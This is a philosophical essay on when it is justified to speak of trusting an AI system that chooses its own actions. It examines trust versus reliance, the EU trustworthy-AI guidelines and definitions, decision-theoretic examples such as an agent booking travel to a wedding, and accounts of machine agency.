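# When it is justified to speak of trusting an AI system that chooses its own actions

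## Trust, reliance and the question about machines

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). They ask what happens when a person hands a task to a machine and stops checking on it, whether "trust" is the right word for that, and what evidence would justify it. They use "AI" broadly. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, defines it as any machine that uses an algorithm or a statistical model for work that usually takes human intelligence, which covers both route planners and chatbots.

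Most of the vocabulary comes from work on trust between people, and that work is fairly recent. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier searched the great moral philosophers for a general account of trust and found hardly a sketch of one. Much of the later literature starts from her article. Trust between people is still the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers would accept talk of trust in institutions, science or robots only if these cases share important features with trust between people. The main dispute about machines is over which features those are.

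### Who trusts whom, and with what

Trust involves at least a trustor, who trusts, and a trustee, who is trusted. It usually also involves a task, because people seldom trust anyone with everything. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) give the example of a patient who trusts a physician to prescribe medicine but not to repair a car. Philosophers commonly write the relation as "A trusts B to do X".

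Baier puts a valued thing in the third place instead, so that A trusts B with C, which might be a child, a secret or a reputation. Looking after something takes judgement, so the trustee normally has some discretion, meaning room to decide what to do as well as to do it. The wording "to do X" hides this. To show that discretion has limits, Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. He may be full of goodwill, but he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him, and so has been untrustworthy as a babysitter. A reader for the journal objected that some trust leaves no discretion at all, as when a parent sends a child to post a letter at the corner. Baier replied that life is full of surprises. On Inauguration Day in Washington, for example, the authorities sealed the mailboxes, and a child who finds the box sealed has to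 decide what to do with the letter.

Leaving discretion to someone means accepting a risk. A trustor can reduce the risk by monitoring the trustee or constraining what the trustee may do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that past some point, the more she does this, the less she trusts.

Following earlier work by Castelfranchi and Falcone, Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, adds a fourth place to the trust relation, making it R(A, B, φ, G): the trustor A trusts the trustee B to perform the action φ, and G is the goal that makes φ worth performing. Suppose a driver trusts a navigation program to pick a route, and it picks a toll motorway. That route will do if her goal is to reach a shop before it closes, but not if her goal is to save money. The fourth place matters most when the trustor states only the goal, because she does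 not know what φ will be when she hands the task over, and she is also trusting B to find it.

Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, also adds a fourth place to the trust relation, but uses it for the context. Kearns used to lend a car to a friend with a new licence, until the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. The friend may still drive alone around the neighbourhood, but not in the city. Kearns considers and resists the reply that driving in the city is a different action, which would make the fourth place unnecessary. On either account, context matters in practice for machines, because good performance in one setting is weak evidence about performance in another. Not every case fits these schemes. Chen concedes that A might trust B generally, with no particular task in mind.

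### Relying on something and trusting someone

Most philosophers take trust to include reliance. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) borrow a definition of reliance from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, on which someone relies on X to φ if she acts on the assumption that it will. X can be a person, an artefact or a natural process, and φ can be an action, a piece of behaviour or a process. In this sense, a driver relies on a seat belt and a household relies on its heating in winter.

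Under this definition, X need not have a mind or know that anyone is relying on it. The person relying on X need not be certain either, because on Richard Holton's view of reliance it is enough to plan around the thing's happening. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home under a grey sky is relying on the rain to hold off, even if they have doubts. People rely on the weather in this way but do not trust it, so trust must involve more than reliance.

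Baier's best-known illustration is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that, in the usual telling, his neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, Baier says, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but Kant would not have let them down, let alone betrayed their trust. Their only mistake would have been to assume that he would appear. But if Kant had promised to wake a neighbour for an early coach and then slept in, the neighbour could fairly have blamed him.

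The example of Kant shows that one can rely on a person in the way one relies on a clock, so the difference between trust and reliance is not the difference between people and things. Baier also describes customers who learn that someone has poisoned food in the local shop. They may have to keep buying food there, and may count on the new security guards to deter poisoners. They no longer trust their fellow shoppers to leave the food alone, though they still rely on them to do so.

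Katherine Hawley calls whatever turns reliance into trust the "extra factor". Philosophers disagree about what it is; Baier's answer is the trustee's goodwill. They agree more on how to recognise it: by the reaction that fits a failure. If a computer fails to save important documents, Chen writes, its owner may well feel disappointed, but it would seem strange for her to resent the machine or feel betrayed by it. Durán and Pozzi make the same observation about a dead light bulb and a car that will not start. Chen explains the contrast with Margaret Urban Walker's distinction between expecting that something will happen, as when we expect that a bulb will light, and expecting something of someone, as when we expect a friend to keep a secret.

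The test is useful but inexact. Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, points out that a trustee can do what she was trusted to do and still betray the trust, for instance if she does it only because someone forces her. In other cases of trust, betrayal hardly comes up. Parents may leave a teenager in charge of the house, half expecting trouble but hoping the trust will teach some responsibility. If trouble comes, they are more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed. The test is harder still to apply to machines. Many people have felt betrayed by a computer, but whether the feeling was fitting depends on what sort of thing the computer is, which was the original question.

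Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, roughly that of deserving trust. Zanotti and colleagues observe that one can call a person trustworthy without saying who trusts her, but "I trust" makes little sense until one says whom. Calling someone trustworthy still usually implies a task, since a trustworthy accountant may be a dangerous driver.

People's trust does not always match how trustworthy someone is. Durán and Pozzi cite a woman who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients did not know this and very likely trusted her. Prejudice can also lead people to withhold trust, because of race or sex, from someone who deserves it.

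### Three questions about machines

People who argue about trust in AI are often answering different questions. One is whether the concept of trust applies to AI systems at all. The owner of a thermostat that leaves her house cold can call it faulty, but whether she can call it untrustworthy is a question about the concept of trust, which testing the thermostat won't answer. Zanotti and colleagues distinguish a negative answer to this question from a negative judgement of the machine. It makes sense to ask whether to trust a person who means harm, even though he is untrustworthy. Critics who reject trust in AI on conceptual grounds hold that machines are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and that calling them either is the same kind of mistake as ascribing colours to numbers.

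Trust is justified when the trustor's evidence about the trustee supports it. Suppose a hospital is considering a program that looks for tumours in X-ray images. The staff will want to know how often it misses one, on which patients the developers tested it, and whether the hospital's own equipment produces images similar to those used in the tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust from well-grounded trust, which is trust in someone who is in fact trustworthy. Good evidence can mislead, so the hospital could be justified in trusting a program that turns out to be bad. Its trust could also be well-grounded but unjustified, if it bought an excellent program on the basis of a brochure alone.

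Whether people do in fact trust machines is a question for surveys and experiments. Everett and colleagues cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half said they were willing to trust AI. Respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and more than AI for managing staff. Reported trust does not always match behaviour. In a cross-cultural study, not yet peer-reviewed, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they changed their judgements to a similar degree on the advice of either.

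Surveys in which people say they trust AI do not settle whether the word is apt. Zanotti and colleagues remark that in everyday language people trust their bathroom scales and rely on their cardiologists, so respondents who say "I trust it" may mean only that they rely on it. Everett and colleagues describe stronger evidence from a preprint, whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Fishermen rely on the moon for their tides, so the participants were apparently drawing a distinction based on something other than reliance. However, the preprint also suggests that people think AI can have good intentions, and if that belief explains why they speak of trust, their usage is only as justified as the belief.

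The answers to the three questions are fairly independent. If talk of trust is not apt for a system, nobody can be justified in trusting it, though they may be justified in relying on it. Even if talk of trust is apt, it may be that nobody should trust the system. And people may trust a system whatever philosophers conclude about the word. Everett and colleagues point to studies of over-trust in AI, including work on risky financial decisions and on telling enemy combatants from civilians.

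### The European Guidelines of 2019

The question of aptness might have stayed a specialists' quarrel if European policy had not come to rest on the word. On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of 52 members that the European Commission had set up, presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and lists seven requirements that a system should meet to earn the name:

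- human oversight, and respect for people's ability to decide for themselves
- technical robustness and safety
- protection of privacy and careful handling of data
- transparency
- fair treatment of different groups, without discrimination
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability

The group defined AI in a separate document. The choice of word in the Guidelines had consequences because they later inspired the Commission's 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act.

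An earlier draft drew more than 500 comments, some of which questioned the word "trustworthy". In AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, commenters including researchers at the University of Basel asked what the word adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether it is supposed to describe the AI, the people behind it, or some combination of the two.

The bluntest criticism came from Thomas Metzinger, a professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Mainz and one of the expert group's 52 members. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he called the Guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. He objected more fundamentally to their title. In a passage reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guiding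 idea of a "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

Metzinger's remark and the Guidelines are partly about different things. The seven requirements mostly concern what can be checked in a system or in the organisation that runs it, and a regulator could demand all of them as conditions for reliable or lawful AI. Metzinger's remark is about whether trust is an apt attitude to take towards a machine at all. If he is right, robustness and transparency may make a machine much safer to rely on, but no amount of them will make it trustworthy. His remark also applies to machines in general, both to a thermostat, which switches the heating on at a set temperature, and to a system that is given a goal and works out for itself how to reach it. Anyone who thinks the difference between the two matters to trust has to explain why.

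## The argument that trust begins where the machine decides

Margit Sutrop, a philosopher at the University of Tartu in Estonia, was an early critic of the Guidelines. In *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), she objected that the expert group wanted to build trust in AI but had not explained what trust is, or how anyone could build and maintain it. She also argued that the group had ignored the distinction between trust and reliance, and had not made clear how it chose the values that AI should respect or what would happen if they conflicted. The paper analyses trust by contrasting it with reliance, and asks when talk of trust in AI is warranted.

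Sutrop connects trust with risk. In a talk with the same title at the University of Toronto in October 2019, she said that several philosophers treat a reason to trust someone as a reason not to take precautions or weigh the evidence of that person's trustworthiness. Since AI can bring serious risks, she asked whether it is rational to oppose precautions with AI, and whether people should talk instead about accountable AI and the trustworthiness of the institutions that design and govern it.

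One view, the choice condition, holds that it is justified to speak of trusting an AI system only if the system decides the best action for a complex goal. This wording comes from the expert group's definition of AI. Sutrop (2020) adopted that definition in *Challenges of Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* to specify what she meant by AI, while the choice condition uses it to test when the word "trust" applies.

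### What the definitions of AI require

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published *A definition of AI* in December 2018. The group started from a European Commission sentence that described AI systems as taking actions "with some degree of autonomy" to achieve specific goals. In the group's version, people design the systems and give them "a complex goal". The systems perceive their environment, interpret the data and reason about it before "deciding the best action(s) to take (according to pre-defined parameters)" to reach that goal. The group's 2019 wording, which Sutrop quotes in full, omits the parenthesis about parameters.

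The choice condition makes sense only if it covers any system that picks its action by looking for the best one, even if the system fails to find it. The group took the idea from a standard textbook, which describes an AI system as above all rational, meaning that it chooses the best action for a goal, given some criteria and the available resources. When time or computing power runs short, the system may choose a worse action. If the condition covered only systems that find the best action, a system that chose badly would fall outside it, and nobody could call that system untrustworthy.

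The group's own example suggests that "deciding" also requires little. A floor-cleaning system takes a picture of the floor and works out whether the floor is dirty. If it is, the system starts the vacuum cleaner, and if not, it stays still. The group describes this as deciding what the best action is, although the system has only two options, as a thermostat does. The floor cleaner is harder to build because it has to interpret the picture, which a machine receives only as a sequence of zeros and ones.

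So only the word "complex" can keep thermostats out of the definition, and the group does not explain what makes a goal complex. In a stricter sense, a goal is complex if there are many ways to reach it and it has parts that the system must weigh against each other. Organising a conference is complex in this sense, but cleaning a floor whenever it is dirty is not, so the group's floor cleaner would count as AI without meeting the choice condition. The group may not have minded, since it was not proposing a theory of agency, let alone of trust. It called its description a "very crude oversimplification" of the field and wrote it partly for readers who are not AI experts.

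EU legislators later defined AI systems differently. Article 3(1) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, describes a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. For "explicit or implicit objectives", it infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". This definition refers to inference instead of complex goals and best actions, and decisions are only one kind of output. A program that infers from an X-ray how likely a tumour is, and leaves every decision to the radiologist, can therefore be an AI system under the Act.

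The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the Definition of an Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) warn against applying the Act's definition mechanically, even to decide which products the law covers, and call for an assessment of each system's specific characteristics. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. The breadth of the Act's category matters more to the question of trust. It includes both systems that choose what to do and systems that only predict, so a system can legally count as AI without meeting the choice condition.

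### The argument and its premises

Baier's idea that a trustee normally has discretion, together with the expert group's definition, gives a short argument for treating systems that decide differently from other machines:

1. Trust requires that the trustor leave something for the trustee to settle.
2. A device that carries out a fixed procedure has nothing left to it.
3. A system that decides the best action for a complex goal does have something left to it.
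4. So talk of trust is apt for the system that decides, and not for the device that carries out a fixed procedure.

The negative half of the conclusion follows. If trust requires leaving something to the trustee, and nothing is left to a thermostat, then nobody can trust a thermostat. The positive half does not follow, because Premise 1 gives only one requirement for trust, and meeting it may not be enough. To reach the positive half, one would have to hold that relying on something and leaving it room to choose already amounts to trust. Philip Nickel tries to defend a claim of this kind with his notion of discretionary authority. Anyone who thinks reliance becomes trust only with goodwill or commitment will reject that claim.

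Premise 1 is open to doubt even if it states only a requirement for trust. Someone who asks a friend to keep a secret seems to trust him, though he only has to keep quiet and has nothing to work out. But Baier's reply about the child and the sealed mailbox suggests that even the simplest errand can go wrong, and that the trustee then has to use judgement. If a colleague asked the friend directly about the secret, for example, he would have to find a way not to answer. The reply also supports premise 2, because a thermostat uses no judgement when something goes wrong. If someone hangs a coat over it, it just keeps responding to the temperature under the coat.

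Defending premise 1 on the ground that the friend always has something to settle, namely whether to keep the secret at all, would undermine premise 3. The friend does have that choice, and it is probably a large part of why we say that we trust him. But according to the expert group, current AI systems receive their goals from people and do not define their own, though some have more freedom over how to reach them. If "something to settle" means whether to do the task, then, premise 1 looks strong but premise 3 fails. The phrase has to mean the same thing in both premises, so defenders of the argument have to take it to mean how to do the task. Premise 3 then looks strong, but premise 1 is more doubtful and needs Baier's reply to support it.

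Premise 2 depends on what counts as a fixed procedure. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* that technical artefacts are reliable because they "offer no surprises" as long as they work properly and follow certain procedures. A thermostat makes no decision in this sense, because someone who knows its rule and the temperature of the room can say whether the heating will come on.

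Every computer program follows a procedure. A route planner may run the same search method on every trip. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many small processing units, then uses the connections that training produced. A system that decides "according to pre-defined parameters", in the expert group's bracketed words, could easily pass for one that carries out a fixed procedure. If "fixed procedure" covers all of these, no program has anything left to decide, and premise 3 is false.

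The natural solution is to distinguish a procedure that fixes the action from one that fixes only how to search for an action. Under the rule "heat below 19 degrees", the temperature determines what the thermostat does. A search method determines how a route planner compares routes, but the user may not know which route it will return. This distinction saves premise 2, but the argument now depends on whether searching for an action in this way counts as deciding on one, and settling that requires an account of what deciding involves.

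### "Only when" and "whenever"

People who say that trust begins where the machine decides may mean that it is justified to speak of trust *only when* the system decides the best action for a complex goal, or that it is justified *whenever* the system does so. Deciding is a necessary condition on the first reading and a sufficient one on the second. Strictly speaking, the choice condition is the "only when" claim.

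The "only when" and "whenever" claims each need an assumption that is not among the premises. Let T stand for "talk of trust in the system is apt", L for "the trustor leaves the system something to settle", and D for "the system decides the best action for a complex goal". Premise 1 is T → L and premise 3 is D → L. The "only when" claim is T → D, which requires L → D in addition to premise 1. The "whenever" claim is D → T, which requires L → T in addition to premise 3.

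The claim that any system with something left to decide has a complex goal (L → D) is doubtful. In *Trusting Intelligent Machines* (2018), Andras, Esterle and colleagues mention AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go and whose choice of moves even a human expert can hardly retrace. Its programmers left it a great deal to decide, but its goal is simply to win, and it does not have to balance that against anything else. A defender of the choice condition could drop the word "complex" and require only that the system choose its own means. That seems better than calling AlphaGo Zero's goal complex, but the group's floor cleaner may then also meet the condition, unless some choices are too small to matter.

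To refute "only when", a critic needs a machine that people can aptly speak of trusting even though it does not decide in this sense. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) describe a form of trust that would supply many such machines. They call it simple trust, which is roughly the willingness to rely on something in the absence of control, and it is the least cognitively demanding form in their account. A householder who has stopped checking the thermostat seems to trust it in this way. A defender will answer that this is merely reliance, so the example refutes the claim only for those who already accept simple trust as trust.

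To refute "whenever", a critic needs a system that decides but that we cannot aptly speak of trusting. Critics who think a trustee must be able to respond to being trusted have many candidates. *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, draws on the philosopher Karen Jones, who points out that people, unlike cars or the weather, can respond to what others expect of them. The post argues that we cannot trust AI because it does not respond to trust in the way humans can. If that is right, even a system that makes excellent choices is a counterexample, because it can serve the user's goal without responding to the user's trust.

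Donati (2024) holds in *Human-AI interactions* that dealing with autonomous agents is morally more complex than relying on inanimate objects, but is still not genuine trust. Someone who agrees with her can accept that it matters whether a machine decides and still deny that we trust a machine whenever it does.

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous bears on whether we should trust it, not on whether we can, so it does not refute the claim that trust is possible whenever a system chooses its own actions. *Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, also distinguishes these two questions.

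### A thermostat, a route planner and an agent with a budget

An ordinary thermostat makes no decisions in pursuit of a complex goal, so the "only when" claim implies that nobody can aptly speak of trusting it. The "whenever" claim covers only systems that do make such decisions, so someone who accepts that claim alone can still say she trusts her thermostat.

Now suppose the manufacturer adds a program that follows the hourly price of electricity and weighs the cost of heating against the residents' comfort. It may heat the house at four in the morning, when electricity is cheap, and let it cool a little in the evening. Balancing cost and comfort is a complex goal in the strict sense, because the two conflict and there are many ways to balance them. The "whenever" claim therefore implies that it is now apt to speak of trusting a thermostat. Some people will accept that, but anyone who already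 thought a thermostat could not betray them will probably still think so after the upgrade. This makes the upgraded thermostat an awkward case for the "whenever" claim, even without a theory of motives.

It is harder to say whether the route planner meets the choice condition. If the driver asks for the fastest route, the program ranks the routes by time and has nothing to trade off. If she asks it to consider tolls and fuel as well, it has to trade off all three, and its goal becomes complex. Whether the planner meets the condition can therefore depend on the driver's settings, which is a strange result if the condition is supposed to pick out a kind of trustee.

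The planner also shows that premise 3 is incomplete. It only proposes a route, which is a recommendation in the AI Act's terms, and the driver still controls the car. The same planner has almost no discretion when a taxi driver who knows the city checks every suggestion, but nearly full discretion when a tourist follows it through the same streets at night. A system's ability to choose is therefore not enough to give it discretion, and premise 3 should add that the trustor must also let the system act on its choices.

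The argument applies most clearly to an agent with authority to spend money. Suppose an office manager gives an AI agent a company card with a limit of 3,000 euros and asks it to arrange a two-day meeting for eight people. The agent has to choose the hotel itself, and to weigh price against travel time and cheap bookings against ones it can cancel. The card limit is a precaution, but it still leaves the agent many decisions. If the manager approved every booking, the agent would be in the same position as the taxi driver's route planner.

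Suppose the agent books a cheap hotel an hour from the station and cannot get a refund when the date changes. The agent has not malfunctioned or exceeded its budget, but the manager can still complain that it chose badly. She could complain that an ordinary thermostat was broken or set wrongly, but not that it had chosen badly. This is good evidence that discretion matters, because it brings a new kind of failure and criticism. It is weaker evidence for trust, because a chess player can criticise a program's move without feeling let down by the program, and the manager's complaint may be of the same sort. To show that the agent has let her down, someone who holds that trust begins where the machine decides needs more than the fact that it had a choice and made it poorly.

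### Layers of trust

Andras and colleagues distinguish three levels of trust rather than looking for a single point where it begins. In inductive trust, a person trusts something because it has acted as expected before, in her own experience or in that of someone she believes. In social trust, she sees the machine as strategically pursuing goals and considers how it is likely to act if those goals differ from her own. Moral trust rests on a shared sense of right and wrong that can override strategic concerns.

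An ordinary thermostat can earn inductive trust, so on this view too the "only when" claim is false for at least one kind of trust. The disagreement may be partly about what "trust" means. Andras and colleagues describe inductive trust as an estimate of expected outcomes, which is close to what most philosophers mean by the grounds for reliance. They also put "trust" in quotation marks when they introduce the levels.

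Inductive trust works less well once a machine chooses its own means, and past results are then often a better guide than past actions. For example, a satellite navigation system one day sends a driver along an unfamiliar route. Her trust suffers, because a few surprises are likely to count for more than a long record of expected behaviour. If the system explains that an accident has blocked the usual road, she can disregard the surprise. But the detour was the right choice even without the explanation, and it would not have reduced her trust if she had expected the system to get her there on time rather than to take the same route every day.

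A system can meet the choice condition without raising the question of social trust, because the condition concerns a goal that someone gives the system, while social trust concerns goals that the machine has. The office manager's agent, for example, could choose between hotels with no aim except hers. But if the company behind it earns a commission from certain hotels and has built the agent to favour them, the agent pursues something she did not ask for, and she has reason to think strategically about its choices. Andras and colleagues list several things that support trust in that situation, including repeated dealings, a reputation based on users' ratings, and competition from rival systems. They also warn that the programmer's real intentions may be hard to see.

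They also warn that people tend to read too much into their relationships with machines and to think of them in social or moral terms when nothing warrants it, especially if they cannot see how the machine works. A system that decides the best action for a complex goal will often be opaque in this way, so users may have the strongest impression that it has aims of its own when they are least able to check.

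## What it takes to decide the best action for a complex goal

Premise 3 of the argument is that a system which decides the best action for a complex goal has something left to settle. Testing it requires some account of what deciding the best action consists of. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, offers a standard answer for cases where nobody can be sure how things will turn out: choose the action with the highest expected value. The expected value of an action is the average worth of its possible outcomes, with likelier outcomes counting for more:

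EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if one takes action a, U(o) is the value of that outcome, and Σ means summing over all outcomes. A ticket that pays 10 euros if a fair coin lands heads, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 euros. Someone who chooses by expected value would buy it for 4 euros but not for 6.

A program that chooses this way needs a list of options, the probabilities of their outcomes, and the value of each outcome. A change in any of these may change its choice. The probabilities are a matter of fact, but the values usually depend on what somebody wants.

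### Getting a family to a wedding

Suppose a family asks an AI agent to get them to a wedding in another city. The agent finds a bus, a train and a flight. Let V be what arriving on time is worth to the family in euros, and suppose arriving late is worth nothing. Each option's score is then its probability of arriving on time times V, minus its cost.

| Option | Cost (euros) | Probability of being on time | Score if V = 1,000 | Score if V = 1,500 | Score if V = 3,000 |
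|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 180 | 0.70 | **520** | 870 | 1,920 |
| Train | 420 | 0.90 | 480 | **930** | 2,280 |
| Flight | 560 | 0.97 | 410 | 895 | **2,350** |

The train costs 240 euros more than the bus and raises the probability of being on time by 0.20. It is worth the extra money if 0.20 × V is more than 240, that is, if V is above 1,200. The flight costs another 140 euros and adds only 0.07, so it is better than the train if V is above 2,000. The bus is therefore the best choice when V is below 1,200, the train when V is between 1,200 and 2,000, and the flight when V is above 2,000.

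The agent can look up the fares and estimate the probabilities from past delays, but it can't look up V, which depends on who is travelling. The bride's parents would presumably put it much higher than a distant cousin would. If the family never stated V and the agent books the train, it has acted as if V lay between 1,200 and 2,000, because the train is the best choice under this scoring only in that range. This is true even if no such number appears anywhere in its program. The family left open how much of their money punctuality was worth, and the agent used discretion in settling it.

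If the family told a second agent that V is 1,500, that agent would also book the train, but only by calculating. Anyone with the same figures would get the same answer, and booking the bus would be an arithmetic mistake. The first agent could book the bus without making an arithmetic mistake, and the family could still complain that it had misjudged what the wedding meant to them.

The second agent is a problem for premise 3 as it stands. Its goal is complex, because there are several ways to reach it and cost conflicts with punctuality, and the agent picks the best action. But the family has already decided how to weigh cost against punctuality. The agent still had to find an answer the family did not know, but a pocket calculator also finds answers its owner does not know. The premise is easier to defend if it covers only systems that decide how to weigh the parts of a goal against each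 other when the user's instructions leave this open.

Users can settle the agent's choice without giving an exact figure. If the family says that being on time is worth between 1,300 and 1,900 euros, the train is the best option throughout that range. If they say "whatever it costs", the best option is the flight. If they say only that it is worth at least 1,500 euros, they rule out the bus, but the agent still has to choose between the train and the flight. An instruction therefore leaves the agent discretion if the values of V it allows do not all favour the same option.

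Most instructions are vaguer than this, because people give them in ordinary language. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, "in line with the user's expectations". They warn that greater autonomy leaves more room for accidents when users give poor instructions or the assistant misreads them. By their definition, the agent has to aim at the family's V rather than any V it likes, and it may have evidence of what the family's V is, such as how they travelled to the last wedding.

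An agent that works out V from evidence is sometimes only calculating, with one more quantity to estimate. But people often have no definite V in mind until they have to choose, and in that case the agent has nothing to estimate and sets V itself. Even when there is a V to estimate, the agent has to decide whether its evidence is good enough to act on or whether to ask the family, which hands the decision back to them.

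We can also ask who settled the value of V. If a developer wrote V = 1,500 into the program as a default for all family occasions, the developer settled it, perhaps years before this family needed a ticket. If the agent runs on a neural network, probably nobody wrote down a V, and the agent's tendency to favour the train results from its training. The family did not decide in either case, but this does not mean that the machine did.

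### Whether a chess engine decides

A chess engine picks the best move it can find for a fixed goal. It searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to those, and scores the resulting positions. It then plays the move that leads to the best position it can force. Programmers used to write the scoring rules by hand, for instance counting a rook as five pawns, but many newer engines use a neural network instead.

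The engine seems to weigh things against each other, as when it gives up a pawn to expose the enemy king, but pawns and exposed kings count only as means to winning. Chess is finite, so every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, and there is a fact about which moves preserve the best result. An engine that overvalues its pawns is therefore wrong about chess. If the wedding agent overvalues punctuality, it is wrong about the family, but there may be no fact about the family that determines how much punctuality should count.

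The chess engine therefore resembles the agent that was told V, although no human could follow its calculation to the end. The engine does not meet the choice condition if "complex goal" has its strict sense. If a defender drops the word "complex" so that AlphaGo Zero qualifies, the engine meets the condition too, but so does the agent that was told V. A small change would give the engine a complex goal in the strict sense. For example, a parent might ask it to play so that a nine-year-old learns something and still enjoys the game, and let the program decide how to balance the two.

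For a single choice, the line between settling and calculating is fairly sharp, because the instructions either determine the best option or they do not. But a trip involves many choices, including the hotel, the luggage and how early to leave, and the family may have settled only some of them. The choices also differ in importance. An agent that is allowed to choose only the train seats has discretion, but hardly enough to make anyone ask whether they trust it.

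Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, draws a different distinction, between "bounded" and "adaptive" agentic systems. A bounded system may plan, delegate and act, but only with the tools, information and stopping conditions that people fixed in advance. An adaptive system may go beyond fixed bounds, for example by turning a component that carries out tasks into one that coordinates others, provided it keeps to explicit rules about what it may delegate. Alglave concedes that bounds are hard to enforce at present because language models can fail to follow their instructions.

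Alglave's distinction concerns the means a system may use, while the wedding example concerns how it weighs the user's ends. A system can have much freedom in one respect and little in the other. A bounded agent that can only buy one of three tickets still settles V if the family left it open, while an adaptive agent might enlist other programs to search for fares but still work to a figure the family gave it. Ranking systems by how much they decide would require combining these two kinds of freedom, and there is no obvious way to do that.

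The choice condition could still be right, since many useful words have no sharp boundaries. But if deciding is a matter of degree, a defender of the condition has to say either how much deciding is enough to justify speaking of trust, or that speaking of trust is also justified to a greater or lesser degree. The slogan that trust begins where the machine decides suggests a single starting point, but the examples don't show one.

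### Three views of machine agency

If the instructions did leave V open, the machine may have settled V itself, or it may only have produced an output that its makers' work had already determined. Which of these happened depends on what it takes for a machine to be an agent.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders gave an undemanding answer in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They require an agent to be interactive, meaning that it and its environment can act on each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without a direct outside cause; and adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. The wedding agent is interactive when it reads fares and buys tickets. It is autonomous if it checks the fares again overnight without a prompt, and adaptable if it chooses differently after the family complains about the bus.

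According to Floridi and Sanders, whether a system has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", roughly the set of features an observer considers. The family sees only the bookings, so to them the agent has learned from the complaint. An engineer may see an unchanged program that now has one more line to read in its memory file. Both descriptions can be correct, so we can say whether the agent is adaptable only after choosing a level.

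The three criteria do not require a mind, so they are easy to apply to machines. But they give little support to premise 3, because they do not distinguish between the two wedding agents. An agent that was told V can be just as interactive, autonomous and adaptable as one that was not. A spam filter that learns from its user's corrections may also satisfy all three criteria without balancing one aim against another. The criteria identify systems that originate their own actions, and such systems can lack any discretion over ends.

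Daniel Dennett's intentional stance comes closer to what the premise requires. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature. The design stance relies on the assumption that it will work as its designer intended. The intentional stance involves treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. One of his early examples, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), was a chess-playing computer. Even its designers may find it hopeless to predict its next move from the program, but a good player can often predict it by looking for the best move.

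Dennett holds that if one can reliably predict a wide range of a system's behaviour in this way, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it "truly" has them. This clarifies what it means to say that the wedding agent settled V. Suppose the agent books the train for the wedding, the flight for a job interview and the bus for a weekend by the sea. An observer can explain all three bookings by supposing that the agent puts a different value on being on time for each, and can use those values to predict the next booking without having to find a number in the code.

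Dennett also thought that the difference between simple and sophisticated systems was gradual. He imagined adding more and more sensors and connections to a thermostat, and denied that there was any particular moment when it would gain a real picture of the world. The intentional stance barely helps us predict an ordinary thermostat, since its one rule already predicts everything it does, but it helps a great deal with an agent that books travel.

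The usual objection to the intentional stance is that it attributes beliefs and desires too easily. Describing a machine in these terms can help someone predict its behavior even if nothing in the machine corresponds to them. The stance also works for the chess engine, which on this view wants to win. It therefore supports a broad reading of "decides" and gives no reason to require a complex goal. Starke and colleagues argue in *Intentional machines* that medical AI systems display intentions that come to them through technology.

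On the belief-desire theory of action, which philosophers usually trace to Donald Davidson, an action also requires a belief and a desire that together are the agent's reason for it. Braun and Albrecht apply this theory to machines in *The Necessity and Possibility of Trustworthy AI*. Suppose a friend books the train for the family. She wants them to be there on time without spending too much, and she believes the train is the best way to manage that. This belief and desire cause her to book it and, from her point of view, justify the booking.

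According to Braun and Albrecht, one can defend the claim that AI agents have states that play the causal role of beliefs and desires. As far as they know, however, no AI agent has a perspective from which it justifies its actions in terms of what it ought to do. They therefore call AI agents "pseudo-agents", whose behavior has the causes of action and often looks just like it from the outside, but has no justification from the agent's own perspective.

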